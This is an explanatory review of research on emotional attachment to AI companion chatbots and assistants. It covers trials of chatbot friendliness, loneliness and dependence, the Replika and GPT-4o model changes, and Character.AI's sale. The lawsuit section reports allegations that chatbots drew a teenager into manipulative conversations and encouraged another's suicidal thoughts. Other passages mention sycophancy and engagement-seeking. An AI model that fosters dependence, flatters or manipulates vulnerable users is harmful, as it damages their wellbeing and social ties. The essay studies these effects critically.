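Attachment in psychology is also broader than this. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers: wanting to stay close to someone, feeling distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and gaining confidence from them to do things elsewhere. The Friday statement covers the second, and the questions about reliance come fairly close to the third. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. However, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies concluded that the evidence falls short of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

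### Who stayed to say goodbye

The researchers also used a measure that didn't depend on what participants reported about their feelings. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. The pay was the same either way, so anyone who said goodbye did it on unpaid time.

About 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress scores averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left without doing so, which is some evidence that the Friday statement measures more than politeness. In a separate study, 28% said goodbye after a single session. The researchers describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but that figure is the increase in the odds. The share rose by a little over half, and some of that rise may reflect who signed up, because people weren't randomly assigned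 to the two studies.

Friendliness had a less regular effect on goodbyes than on the ratings. The goodbye rate was highest at a moderate level of friendliness, but it was also high at λ = −1, the coldest setting, so the friendly versions as a group did not differ significantly from the unfriendly ones. The researchers suspect that people were curious how such an impersonal chatbot would respond to a goodbye. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels.

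### The strongest effects came at a moderate level

Enjoyment, attachment, the sense of having a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, rather than at the friendliest setting. The researchers compare this with the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes or describes its own life experiences may likewise put people off. The calibration study makes it less likely that people simply found the friendliest version incoherent. Because the trial tested only five levels, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

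To see where real products fall on this scale, the researchers tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Each model answered 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. It also scored the steered Llama's answers for comparison. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and current models clustered around λ = 0.3. Most of them were therefore friendlier than the unsteered Llama and not far from the level with the strongest effects.

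The position of 0.3 depends on the prompts, which came from a set the researchers wrote to test relationship-seeking. Many of them invite it, for instance by having a user ask for emotional support. Requests for recipes and code would presumably draw out less of it. The upward trend is easier to trust because every model answered the same prompts, and it fits the rise in anthropomorphic behaviour in the donated ChatGPT histories. No models released in 2026 were included.

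Another model with the same score may also affect people differently. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, was already much smaller than the leading models at the time of the trial. A current model at λ = 0.5 would probably follow a conversation better and repeat itself less, so people might like it for longer.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In addiction research, liking is the pleasure something gives and wanting is the urge to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. The researchers looked for a mild version of this pattern. They measured liking with the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting with the Friday statement about sadness.

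Friendly versions were more appealing at first, but this advantage shrank over the month as people tired of them and warmed to the unfriendly ones. Boredom with a daily task can't be the whole reason, because it should have affected every version. Feeling understood also declined with every version, by about 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster with friendlier ones. At these rates, the friendly versions' 10-point advantage on this measure would have narrowed by a little over two points between the first Friday and the last. Separation distress increased over the month.

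This matters for how companies train models, because preference optimisation on single answers relies on first impressions, when friendliness is most appealing, a conclusion Gausen also draws. The summary published with the talk also describes the results as "addiction-like patterns", which is stronger than the measurements justify, because being sad that something has ended is different from craving it. The schedule was also fixed, so participants couldn't show how much they wanted the chatbot by using it more or giving it up, as they could at home.

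The researchers also fitted a line to each person's liking and another to their wanting, and sorted people by whether the lines went up or down:

| | Wanting went up | Wanting went down |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking went up** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking went down** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.4% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as at risk of dependence. This percentage means little by itself, because about 25% of people would have ended up in that group if their wanting and liking had each gone up or down at random, like two coin tosses. A tiny change also counts as much as a large one. It is more useful to compare people who had different chatbots, since chance alone would put the same share of each chatbot's users in the at-risk group.

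### What the number needed to harm means

The researchers express this comparison as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share harmed among the exposed − share harmed in the comparison group)

For one more person to show the pattern, 20 people would have to use a friendly chatbot instead of an unfriendly one, according to one version of the paper, or 23 according to the other. The figure of 23 is equivalent to a difference of 4.3 percentage points. For example, if 21 in every 100 people with an unfriendly chatbot showed the pattern, about 25 in every 100 with a friendly one would, including 21 who would have shown it anyway.

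The effect was larger when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot to people who discussed politics with an unfriendly one. The number here is 12 or 11, depending on the version, and 11 corresponds to a difference of 9.1 points. The first group is closer to how people use companion apps, but the two groups differed in both topic and friendliness, so we can't tell how much of the effect is due to friendliness.

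"Harm" is a strong word for an outcome that means one measure rose and another fell over four weeks. Nobody diagnosed a participant with dependence. The analysis was also exploratory and used one-sided tests, which reach statistical significance more easily. The result is better read as an early warning about which chatbots to study for longer than as an estimate of how often people are harmed.

People who already used AI heavily scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than those who had rarely or never used it, and 19.9 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Those with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging but were more inclined to seek AI companionship later. However, none of 104 statistical tests showed that combining a friendly chatbot with emotional topics affected any group more than others. Heavy users tended to score higher with every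 kind of chatbot, including the cold ones, so the trial gives no good reason to think that making chatbots colder would help them in particular.

### No benefit to mental or social health

Participants' mood was 2.9 points more positive after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to an unfriendly one, but this benefit shrank from session to session. It also did not show up in the questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact that participants filled in before and after the month.

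The researchers combined these questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Friendliness changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). A small average benefit or harm over a month is still possible, but an average effect much above an eighth of a standard deviation is unlikely in either direction. Memory made no difference either.

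People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. Those who discussed politics were better off than the one-session group by 0.16, and those who discussed their feelings were about the same as that group. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This assumes that the two studies recruited similar people. It is also a little strange that discussing politics with a chatbot would improve emotional health, which is a reason to test whether the result replicates.

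Everyone in the month-long British trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one. A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The title states the study's conclusion. The study varied how much the AI agreed with people, not how friendly it was, so it doesn't replicate the British trial. But the friendlier Llama in the British trial was also more sycophantic, and the British trial's general questionnaires might have missed a change in how people felt about talking to others.

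Zhao and colleagues instead had ChatGPT users stop using AI, and found that loneliness fell. This is compatible with the British result, because a chatbot could make people lonelier by taking up their time whether its manner is warm or cold. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but the fall did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. A month of ten-minute conversations may be too short for that to happen.

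## Dependence over months, and what happens when a chatbot changes or closes

Studies of chatbots and loneliness seem to contradict each other, often because they measure loneliness at different times and compare chatbot users with different groups. A chatbot can make people feel less lonely for an evening and still do them no good, or even some harm, over a month.

### Relief that may not last

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of short-term relief. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion helped about as much as the person and more than the videos. People also got more relief from it than they had expected.

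Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* reports that a chatbot had no effect on loneliness when researchers instructed it to be useless. A helpful but unemotional chatbot reduced loneliness a little, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one reduced it most. The relief depended partly on how competently the chatbot handled the conversation, but more on whether people felt heard.

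In another experiment, people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the conversations reduced their loneliness throughout the week. A week is short, and ratings taken just before and after a conversation can't show a lasting change, because someone could feel better after each conversation and be just as lonely again before the next.

A two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students suggests that a chatbot can ease a bad mood without reducing loneliness. Some students texted with a supportive chatbot, some texted with another first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a short journal entry each day (beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract). Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. But UBC News' *Texting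 with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end, although the chatbot's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did.

The human partner had an advantage that has little to do with conversation, because a new student who texts a classmate gains an acquaintance starting the same term at the same university. The two can build personal common ground and may meet. Students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue after the study ended. The result might be different for people who have no suitable stranger to text, such as those who are housebound.

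### A trial with a group that carried on as usual

The largest of these trials took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The others carried on as usual. By the end, those who had been asked to talk to an AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they had enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family.

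This is strong evidence that the instruction to have these conversations made people lonelier, because it was randomly assigned. It also fits the study in which Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users stop using AI and found that loneliness fell. However, the increase in loneliness may have been small. The trial had 12,365 participants, about half in each group, so if all of them finished, a difference of only about 0.035 standard deviations would be statistically significant. Many people would not notice a change that small in themselves, although it could matter across a population.

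It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the AI. Only the first group had to find something personal to discuss every day for four weeks. Dwelling on one's problems every day might lower a person's mood even if they wrote in a notebook instead. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone. A third group that kept a daily journal would help separate the effect of the AI from that of the task.

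Nicholas Epley, whose theory of anthropomorphism appears above, gave Osmonbekov a different explanation, which is that talking with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people felt more heard by an AI than by a human, unless the feeling fades or relieves less loneliness when it comes from a machine.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot did not differ significantly from a control group in loneliness, social health or relationships. Those who wanted more social connection tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers couldn't assign people to anthropomorphise, so this may reflect other differences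 between people. For example, someone who sees a chatbot as a companion may also be readier to say that it has changed their life.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The French trial compared people who had been asked to use AI with people who had not. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, instead compared different ways of using it. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person at random to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). At the end, they measured four outcomes:

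- **Loneliness**, on a scale from 1 to 4.
- **Socialising with other people**, from 0 to 5.
- **Emotional dependence**, from 1 to 5, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.
- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

The revised version of the paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. Whichever condition they were in, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

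The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. That comparison held daily use constant, which can create a difference where none exists, because the mode itself affected use. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16.

Suppose that half the people in each group have a bad month and grow lonelier, whichever chatbot they use. In the text group, the people having a bad month talk to the chatbot for six minutes a day and the others for four. The engaging voice adds two minutes for everyone in its group, so those having a bad month talk for eight minutes and the others for six. Among the people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are having a bad month and none of the voice users are. Comparing only these people would make the voice seem to protect against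 loneliness, although in this example it has no effect on loneliness.

The link between heavy use and bad outcomes has a similar weakness, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that does not account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, both because of the break-up.

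The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why participants as a whole became a little less lonely and socialised a little less. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited, or 39%, completed the study, compared with 90% in the British trial of friendliness. If people who disliked one version of the chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

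Most people who finished the MIT and OpenAI trial showed few signs of dependence. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20, both near the bottom of the scale. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, hardly more than the required minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

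### A small group of heavy users

To study heavier use, Phang and colleagues examined ordinary ChatGPT accounts. They used programs to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT using a pet name. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak with ChatGPT aloud. They followed "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of its users.

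Even among about 6,000 of these power users, the typical user showed most of the emotional cues in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. An average over all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be dependent.

Over about three months, emotional cues mostly held steady or declined, but they increased in a small group of users. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives caused the increase. Users who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey also tended to have conversations in which it used pet names and referred to a relationship. This is also hard to interpret, because ChatGPT may have been copying the users' own language.

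The data come from late 2024 and cover people who used voice mode. In an earlier sample, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, so emotional use was probably even rarer among all ChatGPT users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a very small percentage could be a lot of people.

### How loneliness and heavy use can cause each other

Loneliness can plausibly lead to heavy chatbot use, since a chatbot is available at two in the morning, when most friends are not. Heavy use can also plausibly lead to loneliness, because it takes up time and may make ordinary company seem like hard work. Loneliness normally prompts people to seek company, so a chatbot that relieves it for the evening may also remove the reason to call a friend.

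An invented example shows what happens if both effects exist. Measure a person's loneliness and chatbot use each month by how far they are above that person's usual level, and suppose that

loneliness next month = 0.5 × loneliness now + 0.2 × use now

use next month = 0.5 × use now + 0.3 × loneliness now

A break-up raises loneliness to 1, while chatbot use is still at its usual level of 0. Over the next three months, loneliness falls to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.22. If the effect of chatbot use on loneliness were 0 instead of 0.2, the figures would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.13. The chatbot makes the loneliness last longer, but the person still recovers. Loneliness would keep growing, as in a vicious circle, only if the product of the two cross-effects exceeded 0.25, and here it is 0.06.

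The example also shows why a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness is poor evidence that one causes the other. The break-up raises both for a while, so heavy users will tend to be lonelier even if chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps, because researchers can check which change comes first.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

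The two halves of the loop therefore rest on different measures. A single question may pick up a change in mood that a broader questionnaire averages out, or its result may be a fluke that would disappear with better measurement. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Still, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions.

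Studies rarely follow people for this long. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review of 17 studies of AI companionship, most of which were labelled longitudinal. Few tracked how people changed during the study rather than comparing them before and after.

### Confiding in a companion

Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, more than 200 of whom also donated their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the results, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship. People who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, and this link was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more sensitive things.

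That last finding is surprising at first, because confiding in another person usually goes with feeling better. Zhang and Zhao point out that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to serious distress. But people in distress also have more sensitive things to disclose, and because the survey measured everyone only once, it can't show whether disclosure lowered well-being or low well-being led to disclosure. It also doesn't establish that the chatbots made anyone lonelier, despite the headline.

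The survey's count of companion users also depends heavily on the question. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but slightly more than half used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. People may download an app out of curiosity and come to see the chatbot as a companion, much as the interviewees with AI partners had not been looking for romance.

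A Finnish study of Replika users raises the same problem of cause and effect. The users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than other groups' posts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The university calls this one of the first long-term causal studies. But in interviews with 18 companion users, people often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely or grieving, or when a relationship was breaking down. Those events could also explain the posts, unless the comparison groups had been through similar ones.

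### Attachment, dependence or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call a strong bond with a chatbot. De Freitas sees all four markers of attachment in users of companion apps. Harvard D3 describes some of the evidence. In one study, 14 Replika users made the app part of their daily routine, for example at lunch or before bed. In another, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any person except a family member.

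A review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, disputes this. It found insufficient evidence for either attachment or addiction. The disagreement may be partly about the standard of proof, since it is easier to find each marker in some group of users than to show that the same people have all four and keep them over time. Someone who talks to Replika every night shows one marker, staying close, but may simply have a habit.

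Attachment is also not always harmful. In *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), De Freitas describes a sense of security and support that can make people more resilient. Addiction is a problem by definition, since it usually means that a person has lost control over an activity and continues it despite serious damage to the rest of their life. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, partly because of early clinical observations. Critics reply that researchers have not shown enough serious damage to users' lives.

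Questionnaires make the dispute harder to settle. Many measures of "AI dependence" adapt questions about smartphones or social media, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some may mix up emotional and functional dependence. For example, a programmer with a deadline and a widow who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might both agree that they would be anxious without their chatbot. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which people felt "incomplete" without access to AI, but they might have been missing either help or company.

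When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal, but adds that it may not be clinically diagnosable. People also grieve when a spouse dies, so distress at losing a chatbot doesn't settle whether someone was addicted to it.

It would be more informative to see whether a replacement helps. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes studying people who cannot adapt to losing one particular AI relationship, separately from people who depend on AI in general. The author stresses that this is a proposed distinction and not an established syndrome. A simplified version of the idea gives three different predictions:

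| The user's bond | What the user misses | Would an equally capable chatbot replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | Help with tasks | Yes |
| Addiction to chatting | The activity | Probably |
| Attachment to one chatbot | That particular character | No, or only slowly |

One person may have more than one of these bonds. Researchers could not ethically take away people's chatbot companions to study the effects, but companies sometimes remove them for their own reasons.

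### Replika in 2023

Replika let users role-play erotically with their companions until February 2023. Its developer, Luka, abruptly removed the feature after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025.

After an update changed Replika, users felt that somebody had gone, not only that they had lost a feature. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that the change made customers feel that their companion's identity had ended, and that this feeling predicted mourning.

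De Freitas and his colleagues later compared this event with the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. They examined 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products and looked at the 30 days before and after each change. Boles gives these figures:

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
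| Share of posts about losing an attachment that mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Almost any unpopular update would produce more negative posts, so the first two rows are weak evidence of attachment. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased, and users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else", which is stronger evidence. The larger change at Replika makes sense because its customers had signed up for a companion.

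The last row counts words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which people also use loosely. It covers only posts that expressed this kind of loss, so it doesn't mean that 20% of Replika's users were in crisis. People who post on a forum about a chatbot are likely to be keener on it than most users.

Evidence from these events avoids one weakness of the studies of heavy use. The company chose the date, so a bad week in a user's life can't explain why thousands of people became upset at the same time. But the reactions don't show whether the companion had been good or bad for its users until then, because people may grieve for a companion whether it was helping or isolating them.

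### The end of GPT-4o

The removal of GPT-4o is a closer test of whether a replacement helps, because OpenAI offered one immediately. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. GPT-5 was reportedly less warm and less sycophantic. Someone who used ChatGPT only for work should have been satisfied with a model that did the work at least as well.

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts referred to practical dependence, and their writers thought GPT-5 was less creative or less nuanced. About 27% showed signs of attachment. Their writers treated GPT-4o as a source of emotional support with its own personality, and some had given it a name, such as Rui or Hugh. These percentages come from people who joined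 a campaign, so they don't measure how common such attachment was among ChatGPT users in general.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies, The Guardian reported. He called it a mistake to withdraw older models suddenly when people relied on them in their work. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

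These users mainly lost a familiar way of speaking. ChatGPT's saved memories carry over between models, so GPT-5 could draw on the same notes about a user's job, family and fears. It still felt like a stranger to some users. In the experiments on imitating real people, a model's style also did more than its memory to convince acquaintances. A chatbot's perceived identity seems to depend more on how it speaks than on what it has on record about someone.

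Users with chatbot companions try to preserve their companion's way of talking. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which appears to draw on the same 13 interviews as *Large Language Lovers*, identifies model updates as a major threat to these relationships. Users respond by steering the new model, for example by writing instructions for its behavior. Those who keep a memory document can also give that document to the new model. This restores the facts fairly easily, but a written description of how the old model talked reproduces its manner much less well.

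OpenAI's earlier survey contained a hint of this. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users whether a change in the chatbot's voice or personality would upset them. Both heavy users and others seemed sensitive to such changes, heavy users slightly more so.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Some families blame chatbots for worse harm than grief over an update. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters, that they had drawn him into sexualised and emotionally manipulative conversations, and that the company had released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google, which had close business ties to Character.AI.

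In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling didn't endorse the allegations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. Because those cases settled, no court decided in them whether a chatbot had caused or contributed to a death.

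Companies that make general-purpose assistants have faced similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied that it was responsible for his death.

The studies of loneliness can't resolve cases like these because they estimate average effects on adults or students, mostly over a few weeks. A product with little average effect could still seriously harm one person. It's also possible that a teenager turned to a chatbot because they were already in despair. Deciding what happened requires evidence about that person, such as the full conversations and what else was going on in their life.

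### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney made the opening offer for some of the assets.

The company announced the results of the auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court has yet to approve either sale and plans a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

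US states have raised objections over the chat logs of some 21 million American accounts. Character.AI denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says the data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

An attached user must choose between risking the loss of the companion's record of their conversations and letting a company they never chose hold some of the most private things they have ever written. The announcement promises to maintain privacy standards but doesn't mention whether the buyer may train new models on the chats. South Korea's Lee Luda chatbot showed what can happen when a company uses private conversations in ways their writers did not foresee.

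Under the terms of the sale, neither the accounts of users under 18 nor their data will transfer. This protects their privacy, but presumably they will also lose any characters and chats they still have. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on the psychology of grief to propose that companies plan such endings, giving users some closure and directing them towards other people. Character.AI did not say in its announcement how it will tell its younger users.

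## Ways to make chatbots less familiar, and what they cost

People who grieved for Replika or GPT-4o had become attached to a way of speaking, so making an existing chatbot less warm takes that away from them. A chatbot that never sounded like an old friend avoids that problem but may comfort people less. Developers can change the wording of replies, the training of the model or the product around it, and lawmakers can require such changes. Most of these remedies have been little tested.

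### Editing the replies

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, collected ways to make chatbot text less human-like. They took nine kinds of edit from earlier papers, then asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. Each person worked on four of the 700 examples, and two people saw each example. The final list has 28 kinds of edit, 15 of which came only from the participants.

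The participants had a broad idea of what sounds human. In about 80% of the examples, at least one of the two participants found something human-like. Some objected to "I", "we" or a compliment, others to a long answer that seemed to show thought, and a few to factual or grammatical mistakes.

Three of the edits directly affect familiarity. The first removes text suggesting that the system remembers a past, the second removes empathy or care for the user, and the third removes interest in the user's views, including questions such as "How does this make you feel?" Only the first is clearly an improvement for a chatbot that presumes too much. Asking about the user is often a grounding act, and applying the whole list would delete those questions along with the invented memories.

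The table applies some of these edits to the reply from the first section. The rewritten replies are invented.

| Edit | Reply to "I can't face tomorrow" | What the reply still presumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | "You always get like this before a big day, and you always get through it." | A big day, earlier big days, how the user coped, and that the chatbot knows all this |
| Disclose that it is an AI | "As an AI I don't have feelings, but you always get like this before a big day, and you always get through it." | The same |
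| Sound more mechanical | "Anxiety before major events is common and usually passes." | That tomorrow holds a major event and the user is anxious about it |
| Remove the shared past | "That sounds hard. You'll get through tomorrow." | That the user will cope |
| Ask | "That sounds hard. What's happening tomorrow?" | That something in particular is happening |

The mechanical reply sounds the least human but makes more assumptions about the user than the last one, which contains both sympathy and a question. So making a chatbot less human-like doesn't necessarily make it less presumptuous. Asking is also the safest choice here, because a question gives a user who is thinking of suicide an opening to say so, while "You'll get through tomorrow" tends to discourage further discussion.

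There is little direct evidence on how well such edits work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human. Cheng and colleagues collected edits without measuring their effect on users, and they note that some edits could backfire. When a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012, one participant changed "teenager" to "AI" but kept the dates, so the reply still implies that the chatbot had a youth. Participants also added expressions of doubt to some replies and removed them from others. Both changes can make sense, because "it may be true" makes an opinion sound less personal but makes a plain fact sound like a person hesitating.

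The AnthroBench experiment with 1,101 people gives a better idea of the likely effect. Gemini seemed less human when it showed fewer anthropomorphic behaviours, but it still scored slightly above the middle of the scale for how human it seemed.

Less familiar chatbots are less appealing, at least at first. Most of the adolescents who compared two chatbots preferred the one that said it cared. This difference may shrink with use, since people in the British trial came to like the impersonal versions more over the month. Making a chatbot less warm seems to do little harm to accuracy, since the "cold" control models in the warmth experiment mostly did as well as the originals or better. Asking the user questions delays the answer, and in the shopping experiment people who had answered questions checked faulty recommendations less carefully.

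### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a document describing how it wants its models to behave, and also uses it in training. The October 2025 version, the *Model Spec* (2025), gave each rule a level of authority. A "root" rule applied in every conversation, whatever a user or outside developer asked for. A "guideline" was a weak default that applied unless the context suggested that the user wanted something else.

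One root rule, "Respect real-world ties", barred the model from taking part in any relationship that undermined the user's capacity or desire for human ones, and from escalating closeness through "undue emotional familiarity" that the user had not invited. In one example, a user writes that they are feeling a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the model expresses sympathy, offers to listen and asks what would help most. In the rejected reply, it says it wishes it could hold the user and adds "You know I'm always here for you". Those words presuppose that the model has been there for the user before, which would not be true for a new user.

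The rule on ordinary tone was only a guideline. Unless instructed otherwise, the model was supposed to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend" and not assume closeness. A company building a companion on OpenAI's models could therefore instruct it to use pet names, but not to talk users out of seeing their friends.

The document rejects both pretended feelings and coldness. When a user says they are a bit sad and asks how the model is doing, the model jokes in one rejected reply that it feels down too. In another, it says that it is a large language model without feelings, which the document calls "not natural or empathetic". In the approved reply, the model says it is "chugging along as always" and then asks about the user. This is a compromise, since a strict editor would also remove "chugging along".

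Under some of the guidance, the model was not to presume familiarity by making unprompted personal comments, such as telling someone who asked about the weather that the day suited their sense of style. It was to ask specific questions that helped it respond to the user's interests and goals, rather than questions that merely kept the conversation going, which a system trained on engagement might learn to ask.

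Another example comes close to "I can't face tomorrow". A user is dreading Monday and wonders how people do this every week. One rejected reply assures the user "You've totally got this", and another describes the dread as "like clockwork". The document objects that the first exaggerates and the second lacks subtlety. It doesn't object to what either reply assumes about the user, although "You've totally got this" is a prediction about someone the model may know nothing about. ("Like clockwork" has some basis, because the user did mention every week.)

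OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new one as organised around five values, including faithfulness to what people intend and support for their ability to act for themselves. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it drops most of the detailed rules on style and makes style depend more on users' preferences. This could make chatbots more familiar with some people and less familiar with others. If a user prefers an assistant that sounds like an old friend, granting that style preference may also affect how much the user relies on the assistant.

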